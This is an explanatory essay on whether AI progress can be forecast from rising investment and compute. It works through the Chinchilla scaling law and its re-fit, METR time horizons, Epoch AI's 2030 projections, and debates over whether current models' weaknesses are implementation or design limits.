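# Can AI progress be forecast from rising investment? The dispute over scaling and the limits of current models

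## What it means to forecast AI from spending and compute

For more than a decade, companies have improved their artificial intelligence (AI) systems mainly by buying more chips and training larger models on more data. The pattern has been regular enough that forecasters extend the trends in both these inputs and the resulting capabilities. *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, argues that computing power can keep growing exponentially until 2030 as long as investment keeps growing, and that AI progress is fairly predictable from computing power. The report concludes that one can estimate what AI systems will be able to do at a minimum in 2030, and that investment will probably continue because such systems would be worth a great deal of money.

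Some critics of this reasoning doubt that spending can keep growing. Others accept that it can, but argue that today's systems have design faults that no amount of money will fix. Judging between these objections takes some knowledge of what the money buys.

### Training, inference and compute

Most of the dispute concerns language models, programs that take in text (and now often images and sound) and produce more text. A language model is a neural network, which computes its output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Most leading models are transformers, a type of neural network that uses an operation called attention to weigh the parts of its input against one another.

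A training program sets the model's parameters, rather than a person setting them by hand. In pretraining, the first stage, developers feed the model text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The program then adjusts the parameters so that the token that did come next would have received a slightly higher probability. It repeats this trillions of times. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

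After pretraining, a model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers then train it further, largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards good results. The reward may come from people's preferences between answers or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right. Reinforcement learning also produced what the industry calls reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer.

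Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training a model takes. In a transformer, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition for every token the model processes. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations, or about 5.9 × 10²³ for 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

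Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer questions or perform tasks. Because the model's parameters are no longer being adjusted, each token takes only about two operations per parameter, but the company must run this computation again with every use. The total rises with the number of users and the length of the reasoning. Reasoning models also do better on hard problems when given more inference compute. A forecast "from compute" can therefore refer to training compute, inference compute or both, and forecasters do not always specify which.

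Methods improve too. If a new technique reaches the same result with a third of the compute, a company that adopts it and keeps its chips triples its effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year and that efficiency improves two- to sixfold. Together these would raise effective compute ten- to thirtyfold a year. Nearly all of the spread in that range comes from the efficiency estimate, because improvements in methods are much harder to measure than chips.

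### A scaling law, worked through

The regularity behind these forecasts has a mathematical form. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, its data or its compute. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. The team, at DeepMind, wanted to know how to divide a fixed training budget between a larger model and more text. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

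L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures the model's prediction error. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by limited training data. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

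For the earlier example of 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the size penalty is 0.083 and the data penalty is 0.163, so the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.247, or about 1.94. If compute grows tenfold and the increase is split evenly, N and D each grow by the square root of ten, about 3.16, to 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The size penalty then falls to 0.056 and the data penalty to 0.118, which lowers the predicted loss to about 1.86.

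The total loss fell by under 4%, but the part that training can reduce fell by 29%. A loss of 1.94 is equivalent to choosing among about 6.9 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 1.86 to choosing among about 6.5, with a floor near 5.4 tokens. A second tenfold increase in compute would lower the loss by only 0.05, compared with 0.07 for the first. People who expect scaling to continue are right that the formula includes no point at which improvement stops, and people who doubt it are right that each step takes ten times as much compute as the last and lowers the loss by less.

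The law's reputation rests on a test against DeepMind's own Gopher model. Earlier work had led companies to use most of any extra compute to make models larger. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, which implied that the leading models of the day were far too big for the amount of text they were trained on. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With about the same compute, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, using the 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens from the example, and it beat Gopher on nearly every task they tried.

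The constants have held up less well than the advice. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a graph in the original paper and found that the published formula fitted them badly. Rounding β to two decimals had inflated the data penalty by about 13%. The fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best values, as the original team confirmed. The new fit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. Here is the same example under both sets:

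| | Loss, published constants | Reducible part | Loss, re-fitted constants | Reducible part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 0.247 | 1.97 | 0.157 |
| Ten times the compute | 1.86 | 0.175 | 1.92 | 0.104 |
| Change in the reducible part | | −29% | | −34% |

The correction moved the estimated floor of the loss by 0.13, more than the loss falls with ten times the compute. Researchers could thus know quite well how fast the loss was falling, but much less well how far it had left to fall. The advice on how to divide the compute did not change. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) re-read the published graph by a more exact method and still found equal growth as the central estimate, but with uncertainty more than forty times wider than the original paper had stated.

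The formula is now partly of historical interest, because it describes pretraining on text that the model sees about once and has no term for reinforcement learning or inference compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the formula's rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per parameter, is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use has reason to train a smaller model for longer, because each answer will then cost less.

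### From error on text to tasks

The larger omission is that the formula predicts error on text, not abilities such as repairing a program or checking a contract. A lower loss does not convert into such abilities at a fixed rate. By the formula, Chinchilla's loss is only about 0.06 lower than Gopher's, but Chinchilla averaged 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. It did worse than Gopher in four subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics, and scored 32% to Gopher's 37% in the latter.

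Researchers disagree about how well performance on tasks can be predicted. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, pooled existing attempts to predict task performance from pretraining loss and found a close fit to a straight-line trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, had more success predicting test accuracy directly from the training budget rather than from loss. A simple curve worked well on several popular tests, provided that the ratio of tokens to parameters stayed fixed. Their largest model had 17 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of the leading companies.

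These results conflict less than their titles suggest. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that some tasks improve steadily with scale while others level off or get worse. It attributes part of the difficulty of forecasting to averaging the loss over all tokens, which discards information. A forecasting method that kept that information and also used each model's past accuracy cut the error on 66 tasks by 44% compared with the usual curve. Many tasks therefore follow regular patterns, but the pattern has to be established for each task, and a task on which no model has yet made progress has no curve to extend.

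Forecasters therefore wanted a measure of ability that does not depend on one test and does not run out when models reach full marks. The one they now use most is the time horizon, from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. The researchers, most of them at METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software. The shortest take a person seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a trading simulation run 30 times faster. They paid professionals to do most of the tasks and timed them, had each model attempt every task about eight times, and fitted a curve:

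p = σ(s × (log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and s is how steeply success drops as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and zero into one half. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance is 50%, so h is the time horizon. This horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (2025). In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

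A two-hour time horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The model usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person, and its chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 80% horizon is more useful to anyone who needs reliability, and in the original study it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

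The measurement also has weaknesses. One of its main authors, writing for METR (2026), warned that many people overstate its precision. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was four hours 49 minutes, with an error range from under two hours to over 20. The author also noted that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for the systems than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are a factor of ten. The measure is still useful. Its errors tend to push all models up or down together, so the trend is more reliable than any single estimate, but it covers only well-specified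 tasks that a computer can mark.

### Two questions that are easy to run together

Epoch AI's chain contains two predictions. The first is that the inputs (money, chips, electricity and data) will keep growing. The second is that this growth will keep producing the kind of gains it has produced so far. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for the other. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026. Spending on that scale shows that a company and its backers expect a return, but not that the next model will be better. Likewise, a model's failure on an easy puzzle is not evidence about whether anyone can finance the next data center.

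Growth in spending and the gains from added compute can end at different times. Investors could lose patience while added chips were still improving the models, in which case Bengio and colleagues expect progress to depend more on better methods. Investment could also continue after models stopped improving on the things that matter to users, though probably not for long, since investors fund AI in the hope of better models. A forecaster who misjudged the gains would therefore soon misjudge spending and compute too.

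### Implementation limits and design limits

Whether more spending and compute keep producing gains depends largely on what kind of weaknesses current models have. An implementation limit is a weakness that more training, better data, tools or engineering can remove without changing the kind of system. A design limit results from the kind of system and remains until developers change to a different kind. A forecaster can reasonably expect rising budgets to reduce an implementation limit, but forecasting the end of a design limit means predicting an invention, with no trend to extrapolate.

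The difficulty lies in the word "kind", as the example of adding large numbers shows. Models that answered at once were poor at it, and Bengio and colleagues note that the improvement came as a sudden jump, when people prompted the models to work step by step. No parameter had changed, which looks like the removal of an implementation limit. While scaling up, companies then used reinforcement learning to train models to work in steps without being asked, which produced reasoning models. A defender of scaling will say that this is the same transformer, still producing one token after another, with its compute used better. A critic can answer that the weakness belonged to a system trained only to imitate text, and that the system without it was trained toward a different goal and does its working on a scratchpad. They agree about what happened but disagree about whether it counts as a new design,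 and each can claim the result unless both have said beforehand what would count.

Epoch AI counts reasoning models as a success for scaling, because many researchers had foreseen the need to make better use of inference compute and because the training behind them worked only once models were large enough. But it concedes that breakthroughs in method are hard to predict from existing results.

Outsiders sometimes cannot tell whether a model's design has changed. In a standard transformer, attention compares every token of the input with every other, so the computation it requires grows with the square of the input's length, which is a clear limit of the design. In September 2026 Epoch AI measured how long four models take to begin answering as their input grows. The delay rose with the square of the length for two versions of GPT-5.6, but almost in proportion to the length for Claude Sonnet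 5 and Claude Opus 5. Anthropic may have changed the attention mechanism, or its engineers may have found a way to keep the extra computation from showing up in the delay. Timing measurements alone cannot establish which explanation is correct.

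## The case for extending the spending and capability trends

Forecasters who work from compute assume that engineers will keep finding improvements, as they have for fifteen years, and that the pace depends mainly on how much computing power the engineers have. They therefore do not need to know what Anthropic changed inside its models. They reason that investment pays for chips, which supply compute, and that better methods multiply it into effective compute. More effective compute lowers a model's prediction error, and models with lower error score higher on tests and complete longer tasks. Customers pay for the better systems, and developers spend the revenue on more chips.

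### The chain, link by link

The best data are on hardware. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Over the same period, the computation that a dollar buys rose only about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, a company with a flat budget could increase its training compute less than fourfold in five years, while the actual trend gives an increase of more than 1,000-fold. Most of the difference came from buying more chips and some from running them for longer, so compute has grown mainly because spending has grown.

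There is less evidence on methods. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, collected much of it in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). On ImageNet, a standard test of recognizing photographs, the compute needed for a given accuracy fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2021. Estimates for language models are similar but less certain, partly because the leading companies no longer publish their methods. Combined with compute growth of 4.5-fold a year, that rate would raise effective compute about 450,000-fold in five years.

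The scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues relates extra compute to lower loss. In the earlier example, it predicted a loss of 1.94 for a model with 70 billion parameters. With 1,000 times the compute, split evenly between parameters and data, the predicted loss falls to about 1.78, and the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks by 64%.

Forecasters use test results to connect loss to abilities. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, training compute accounts for about 45% of the variation in models' scores. The relationship is real but loose, since models trained with similar amounts of compute also differ in their methods and data. Epoch AI makes the narrower, more defensible claim that once models do better than chance on a test, more compute usually keeps raising the score. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, one of the first models known to have used more training compute than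 GPT-4, scored about 20% higher on GPQA than GPT-4o. The usual gain across many models was 14% for each tenfold increase in compute, so Epoch AI judged the result to be roughly on trend.

### Epoch AI's projections for 2030

Google DeepMind commissioned the fullest forecast of this kind from Epoch AI, which summarized it in *What will AI look like in 2030?* in September 2025. Google has a stake in the answer, though Epoch AI says the conclusions are its own. To forecast the inputs, Epoch AI measured how fast each had grown, examined what had driven the growth, and extended the trend to 2030 unless something would clearly stop it.

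| Input | Recent growth per year | Projection for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training run | 4–5 times | About 10²⁹ operations, 1,000 times the largest runs of 2025 |
| Price of the largest training cluster | 1.9 times | $100 billion to $200 billion |
| Electrical power for the largest run | 2.1 times | About 10 gigawatts |
| Training data for language models | 2.7 times | More generated data, images and video, as public text runs short |
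| Computing capacity of all leading AI chips | 2.3 times | About 600 million H100-equivalents (one equals an Nvidia H100 chip) |
| Revenue of the largest AI developers | 2–3 times | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

A single model's share of the cluster's cost would be billions of dollars rather than hundreds of billions, because a training run occupies the chips for only a few months of a working life of several years. Ten gigawatts is more than all but the largest power plants produce. AI as a whole is projected to use 1.2% of the world's electricity in 2030, or 2.4% if its power use doubles every year.

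Epoch AI estimates the stock of public human-written text at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ tokens, which the largest training runs could exhaust around 2027. Images, audio and video might increase the stock of data tenfold. Models can also generate training data, especially when a program can check the answers. By one estimate, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model from tens of millions of tokens of human-supplied problems and answers, which the model used to generate trillions of tokens of attempts.

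Even as their products become popular, companies have a reason to keep their training and inference compute within the same range, because Epoch AI argues that the two can substitute for each other. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute on inference and one on training. If a tenfold increase in training lets the model do equally good work with a tenth of the inference, the company can use ten units on each and get the same output for 20 units instead of 101. The available figures suggest that companies do keep the two within the same range, with inference taking 60–80%.

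The capability forecasts use a different method. For each field, Epoch AI chose relevant tests, kept only the scores that were probably the best in the world when they came out, and rescaled them so that zero meant guessing and one meant a perfect result. It then fitted an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here t is the date, t₀ is the date at which the best score reaches 50%, and k sets how fast scores rise. If the best score went from 20% to 50% in one year, the curve would give 80% a year later and 94% the year after that.

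Compute does not appear in this formula. Epoch AI fitted the scores against dates, and the compute projection is only a reason to expect the trend to continue. Forecasters therefore cannot use the curve to estimate how much later the scores would arrive if spending grew half as fast. Epoch AI also could not fit a curve for proving a substantial new theorem without help, a task on which models had shown little improvement by 2025. It still thought AI might plausibly do this before 2030. AI systems have since solved major open problems, so progress was fast on a task for which Epoch AI had no curve.

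Epoch AI applied the curves to scientific research, which several AI companies have named as a goal:

- **Software.** The trend pointed to models solving SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues, in 2026. It pointed to 2027 for RE-Bench, whose research engineering tasks take a person about eight hours. Epoch AI expected AI to write complex scientific software from a description in ordinary language by 2030.
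- **Mathematics.** FrontierMath, a set of problems of up to expert difficulty with answers a computer can check, could fall as early as 2027. AI would then help mathematicians fill in sketched arguments and turn proofs into a form that a computer can verify.
- **Molecular biology.** AI would answer open-ended questions about laboratory procedures by 2030 and predict how small molecules attach to proteins. Predicting how any two proteins interact would take longer. A new drug needs about eight years for trials and approval, so few if any drugs approved by 2030 would owe anything to the AI tools of 2025.
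- **Weather.** AI forecasts of temperature, wind and rain could already beat the best conventional ones by 10–30%. One such system trained on 32 chips in five days. Further gains depend mostly on better observations.

The link between spending and results is strongest for work done entirely on a computer, since weather forecasting gains little from a giant cluster and drug development has to wait for patients and regulators. Epoch AI expected AI assistants to raise productivity in desk work in general by at least 10–20%. It based that figure on trials with programmers, but noted that one of the most careful trials had found a slowdown of about 20%.

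### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay used the same trends to reach a bolder conclusion. He estimated that training GPT-4 took 3,000 to 10,000 times as much compute as training GPT-2, and that better methods made that compute 10 to 100 times as effective. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, after that increase, to a smart high-school student.

He then counted forward from GPT-4 to the end of 2027. He thought compute was very likely to grow by two more orders of magnitude and could plausibly grow by three, and that better methods would add another one to three. His total was about five, or a 100,000-fold increase, so he expected another jump as large as the previous one. He also expected "unhobbling", his word for gains from tools and other ways of using abilities that models already have. He concluded that models able to do the work of an AI researcher were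 "strikingly plausible" by 2027. The scenario *AI 2027*, published the following year, turned similar reasoning into a detailed story.

Compute and better methods each contribute half an order of magnitude a year, which adds up to four orders in four years. The fifth would require spending to grow or methods to improve faster than their trends. A more serious problem is that the scale from preschooler to high-school student has no units. Even if the next five orders of magnitude arrive on time, the count doesn't establish that they will improve capability as much as the last five did. Aschenbrenner called the comparison imperfect. He also conceded that companies were running out of internet text, and that without new methods progress would level off despite the spending.

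Epoch AI did not draw his final conclusion. It argues that extending the compute trend cannot predict when AI will match skilled people at every cognitive task, because existing tests may leave out the tasks that are hardest for AI and no one knows how much compute such a system would need. It therefore forecasts only a minimum.

### The argument from history

Both forecasts draw on an older argument by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. His essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that can use more computation had far outperformed methods that build in human knowledge.

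His first example is chess, where most researchers had tried to capture what good players understand about the game. The program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 instead relied on a massive search through possible moves. Go followed the same course 20 years later, except that the programs also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, starting with a US government competition in the 1970s. In computer vision, networks that learn from examples replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

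Sutton also explained why able people kept adding human knowledge to their systems. Computing power is roughly fixed over the few years of a research project, so adding knowledge is the quickest way to improve a system. Over a slightly longer period, computation becomes far cheaper, and the added knowledge gets in the way because it complicates the system and makes it less able to use the extra computation.

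The lesson addresses the objection that compute is a poor basis for forecasts because progress comes from ideas. Epoch AI replies that the most valuable ideas have been those that let researchers use more compute, and that researchers need compute to find and test new ideas. It adds that even the transformer, probably the largest change in method in the period, did not change the trend in training compute. Some researchers agree that advanced AI needs further inventions but expect these to come sooner than the hardware, so hardware would still determine when advanced AI arrives.

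Sutton's argument rests on the falling cost of computation, which continued whatever anyone thought of AI, but the recent growth in training compute depends on budgets, and so on investors' confidence. Aschenbrenner put the old pace of chip improvement, known as Moore's law, at 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a decade, and said that investment had made training compute grow nearly five times as fast. Sutton's argument is also about broad families of methods, search and learning, and doesn't imply that the transformer is the last method needed, so a critic who wants a different learning algorithm can accept all of it.

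### Why forecasters trust the lines

The case for extending these trends rests largely on their record. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, a total increase of between eight and ten orders of magnitude. Epoch AI points out that a forecaster who extended the trend in 2020 would have predicted the size of the largest training run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy. People who doubted such growth often underestimated how much money would be spent, rather than what the technology could do. In 2026 Econlib, an economics website, compared this to the physicist Niels Bohr's reported belief that the Manhattan Project would require turning the whole country into a factory.

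Inputs are also easier to observe than ideas. Chips have prices and data centers draw measurable power, but an unpublished training method is hard to detect until a model comes out. Companies also commit to spending early. In 2025, the spending plans of AI developers and chipmakers already supported growth until about 2028, so forecasters could base part of their forecast on construction schedules.

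The potential returns also support continued spending. Epoch AI estimated that if AI doubled output in a tenth of the tasks people can do remotely, the economy would grow by 1–2%, worth trillions of dollars over time. Doubling output in half of those tasks would add 6–10%. A $200 billion cluster looks affordable compared with such gains, provided that AI delivers them and AI companies collect enough of their value.

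Epoch AI separated several claims that people make when they say scaling has "hit a wall". It found almost no public evidence that the scaling laws for prediction error were failing, and test scores looked roughly on trend. It accepted that each further increase in scale was becoming harder to finance, power and supply with data, but judged that none of these difficulties would clearly stop growth before 2030.

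### Measured links and assumed links

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed the whole field of such forecasts for RAND, a US research organization. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models wrote most of the text under the researchers' direction, and the researchers checked the citations. The review, from April 2026, rates how robust each kind of evidence is:

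| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Trends in compute | High | Compute is necessary for capability but not sufficient |
| Capital investment | High | Markets can form bubbles or invest too little |
| Movement of forecasts toward earlier dates | High | Definitions vary and participants may share biases |
| Continuation of scaling laws | Medium | Assumes that today's designs and tests stay relevant |
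| Specific dates for AGI | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions move the date |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | Economists and AI researchers do not agree on how fast AI will spread |

The ratings cover how consistent and independent each signal is, and Sarma and colleagues state that they do not measure accuracy about dates. The ratings drop when the chain moves from things people can count to things they have to infer, so a forecaster can know with some confidence how much hardware will exist in 2028 and still have little idea what it will make possible.

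An earlier method shows how much the conversion matters. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when training compute would reach levels derived from the human brain, and got a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI. Later analyses using similar models with updated trends got dates around 2030. These models rely on estimates of the brain's computing power that differ by orders of magnitude, and Sarma and colleagues note that the step from brain-sized compute to human-level ability is an undemonstrated assumption.

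The high rating for investment is more doubtful than it looks in the table. According to the review itself, the companies spending the most are often the ones predicting the fastest progress, so their budgets and forecasts are not independent evidence. A company may also spend because it fears the consequences of a rival succeeding first, even if it thinks success is unlikely.

An AI system's average scores may rise without the system becoming dependable. Econlib describes a model by the economist Joshua Gans in which an AI system has answers at scattered points in a space of questions and estimates the answers in between. Scaling adds points and shrinks the average gap between them, so average quality improves steadily. Some wide gaps remain, and users run into them more often than the average would suggest, because a wide gap covers more questions than a narrow one. The model is theoretical,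 but it shows how someone could predict every test score correctly and still overestimate how much work companies will hand over to AI.

Anything that grows at a constant percentage rate appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart, where each equal step upward is a multiplication by the same factor. A straight line shows that the rate has been constant, but that alone is no reason to expect it to stay constant. Sometimes people deliberately keep it constant. The semiconductor industry used Moore's law as a baseline for its planning, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since any company that failed to keep pace would fall behind its competitors. Rivalry between AI companies may keep their spending growing at a steady rate in the same way, for as long as they can afford it.

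Two of the trends Epoch AI projects cannot both continue for long. It projects that the total capacity of leading AI chips will grow 2.3-fold a year, while the compute used in the largest training run grows four- to fivefold. Training compute could grow faster than chip capacity in 2025 because a single large run used only about 2.5% of the world's capacity. If runs stay about as long as they are now, which Epoch AI thinks likely, that share will roughly double every year and pass half in four to six years. Epoch AI expects at least half of the chips to be used for inference by then, so around the end of the decade either chip production has to speed up or the growth of training runs has to slow.

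## The case that current weaknesses are matters of implementation

Slower growth in training runs would matter less if today's models could already do more than people get out of them. Many developers think the models can. They see most weaknesses as matters of implementation, caused by how developers train the models, what tools the models have and how people use them.

This view combines claims that people rarely separate. One is that the model already has the ability but the interface hides it. For example, models could do large sums once people prompted them to work step by step. Another is that the model lacks the ability, but developers can add it by training with the right data and rewards. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential* (February 2026) that scores on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer,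 had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in 15 months.

The remaining claim is that the ability appears with more scale. Amodei saw this in OpenAI's early models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2, which learned from a broad sample of the web, could continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, a rough form of linear regression that nobody had trained it to do.

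The three claims affect a forecast based on spending in different ways. Developers can draw out a hidden ability within weeks and at little cost, so the compute trend doesn't show when this will happen. To train a missing ability, they need suitable examples and a way to grade the results. Only the claim about scale directly links overcoming a weakness to the size of the budget.

### Unhobbling

Aschenbrenner's "unhobbling" is the best-known version of the argument. In *Situational Awareness* he argued that GPT-4 already had most of the raw intelligence it needed, and that developers had left it hobbled in obvious ways.

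One handicap was that models had to answer immediately. A model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, so it can do little for a one-word answer. Writing out steps allows more calculation and lets the model use its own intermediate results. Aschenbrenner estimated that, on mathematics and reasoning problems, this was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in effective compute, and he expected much larger gains to come. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, the few hundred tokens that GPT-4 could use coherently correspond to a few minutes of human thought, and several million tokens correspond to months.

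He extrapolated from a 2021 experiment with the board game Hex, in which about 16 times more compute during play could replace ten times more training. If the same rate held for language models, 10,000 times more reasoning would match roughly 1,000 times more training. That assumption is very uncertain, since Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner, and most office work has neither.

Tools let a model work around some of its weaknesses. A model that makes mistakes in long multiplication can write and run a short program, and a model with outdated training data can search the web. In 2024 models had only a few such tools, but Aschenbrenner expected models to learn to use a whole computer as a person does.

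Context is the text a model can take into account at once. Its maximum length grew from about 2,000 tokens for GPT-3 to more than a million for Gemini 1.5 Pro. With a dictionary and a grammar in its context, Gemini 1.5 Pro learned to use a language almost absent from the internet. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4 to a clever new employee who arrived five minutes ago and has read none of the company's documents, which a long context could hold.

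He also listed the lack of long-term memory. A model's parameters stay fixed after training, so information from one session is lost in the next unless software saves it and puts it back into the context. He thought very long contexts might solve this too.

A scaffold is software that organizes a model's work. It might have one copy of the model write a plan, several others propose solutions and another criticize them. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with a simple scaffold beat GPT-4 without one. On SWE-bench, GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the problems, while a scaffold called Devin solved 14–23%.

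Aschenbrenner's best evidence came from METR, which tested successive versions built on the same GPT-4 base model. The base model completed 5% of METR's tasks, the version OpenAI released completed 20%, and a later version with better training, tools and scaffolding completed nearly 40%. These gains did not require a larger pretraining run. However, they do not show how much of the ability the base model already had, because the later training changed its parameters.

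Reasoning models and agents that operate computers have since supplied much of what Aschenbrenner listed as missing. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that improvements increasingly came from techniques applied after pretraining, although larger pretraining runs still helped. Laboratory leaders still argue about one item on his list, memory.

### What laboratory leaders think is missing

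Continual learning would give a model a lasting memory by letting it improve from experience after training. Amodei said in February 2026 that AI companies might not need it. Broad training already gives models more knowledge than any person has, and they also learn from whatever is in their context, where a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. He thought broad training and learning in context might be enough to produce what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and would at least get most of the way there.

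His main example was programming. He said Anthropic's engineers seldom complain that Claude lacks a year's experience at the company, because it can read the whole codebase before it starts. Patel replied that programming is unusual, since the code records much of what a newcomer has to learn. His video editors spend months learning what he and his audience like. Even on text-only tasks, such as choosing the best clips from a transcript, he found that models did a seven-out-of-ten job and that he had no lasting way to help them improve.

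Amodei expected an AI editor to get the same knowledge by studying earlier interviews and edits, reading the audience's comments and asking questions. The editor would have to operate a computer more reliably and perhaps have a longer context. He called longer context an engineering problem, since developers have to train models on longer inputs and find room in the chips' memory to serve them. Patel pointed out that context lengths had grown little in about two years and that users reported worse results when they filled the context. Amodei suggested that this may happen when a company trains a model on short inputs and then offers it for long ones.

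A long enough context will give a model an editor's six months of experience if that experience can be put into words. If it consists of practiced judgment that the editor could not explain, the model's parameters probably have to change. Amodei said Anthropic was working on that too and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, was less confident that existing methods would be enough. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI would probably need one or two more big breakthroughs. He named continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of context, and long-term reasoning and planning. He wanted experience to change the model itself, and said that this "has not been cracked yet". But he was sure that large models would be a key component of AGI, and rejected the idea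 that they are a dead end.

Demis Hassabis's list of what AI still needs has changed a little. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* quotes an earlier version that named planning, long-term memory and reasoning in general. By 2026 he had narrowed the last item to better reasoning over long periods, but he still listed planning and memory.

Others at his company also distinguish scaling from invention. According to AI寒武纪's summary, *谷歌DeepMind重磅报告*, the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* says that scaling up current methods will not be enough for AGI and that researchers are trying to add continual learning and almost unlimited context. In *What comes after AGI?*, Genewein (2026) treats larger models and new technological paradigms as separate routes from AGI to superintelligence.

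Sutton, whose *Bitter Lesson* forecasters often cite, has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he considers catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, "totally curable". But he would fix it with a different learning algorithm, so he still treats the problem as a limit of the current design.

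In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers what technical obstacle would most likely explain a world without superintelligence in 2036. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra named continual learning and models that excel only at what people build tests for, though he thought such a world unlikely. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed and added that models might remain too poor at checking their own work. People who run AI companies have an interest in believing that their existing products are nearly sufficient, which makes it notable that several of them still think something is missing.

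### Hallucination as a worked case

Models also hallucinate, which means they state plausible falsehoods as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed argument that hallucination is mainly a matter of training and testing, although it looks like good evidence of a design limit. The team, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, explained why pretraining produces false statements and why later training fails to remove them.

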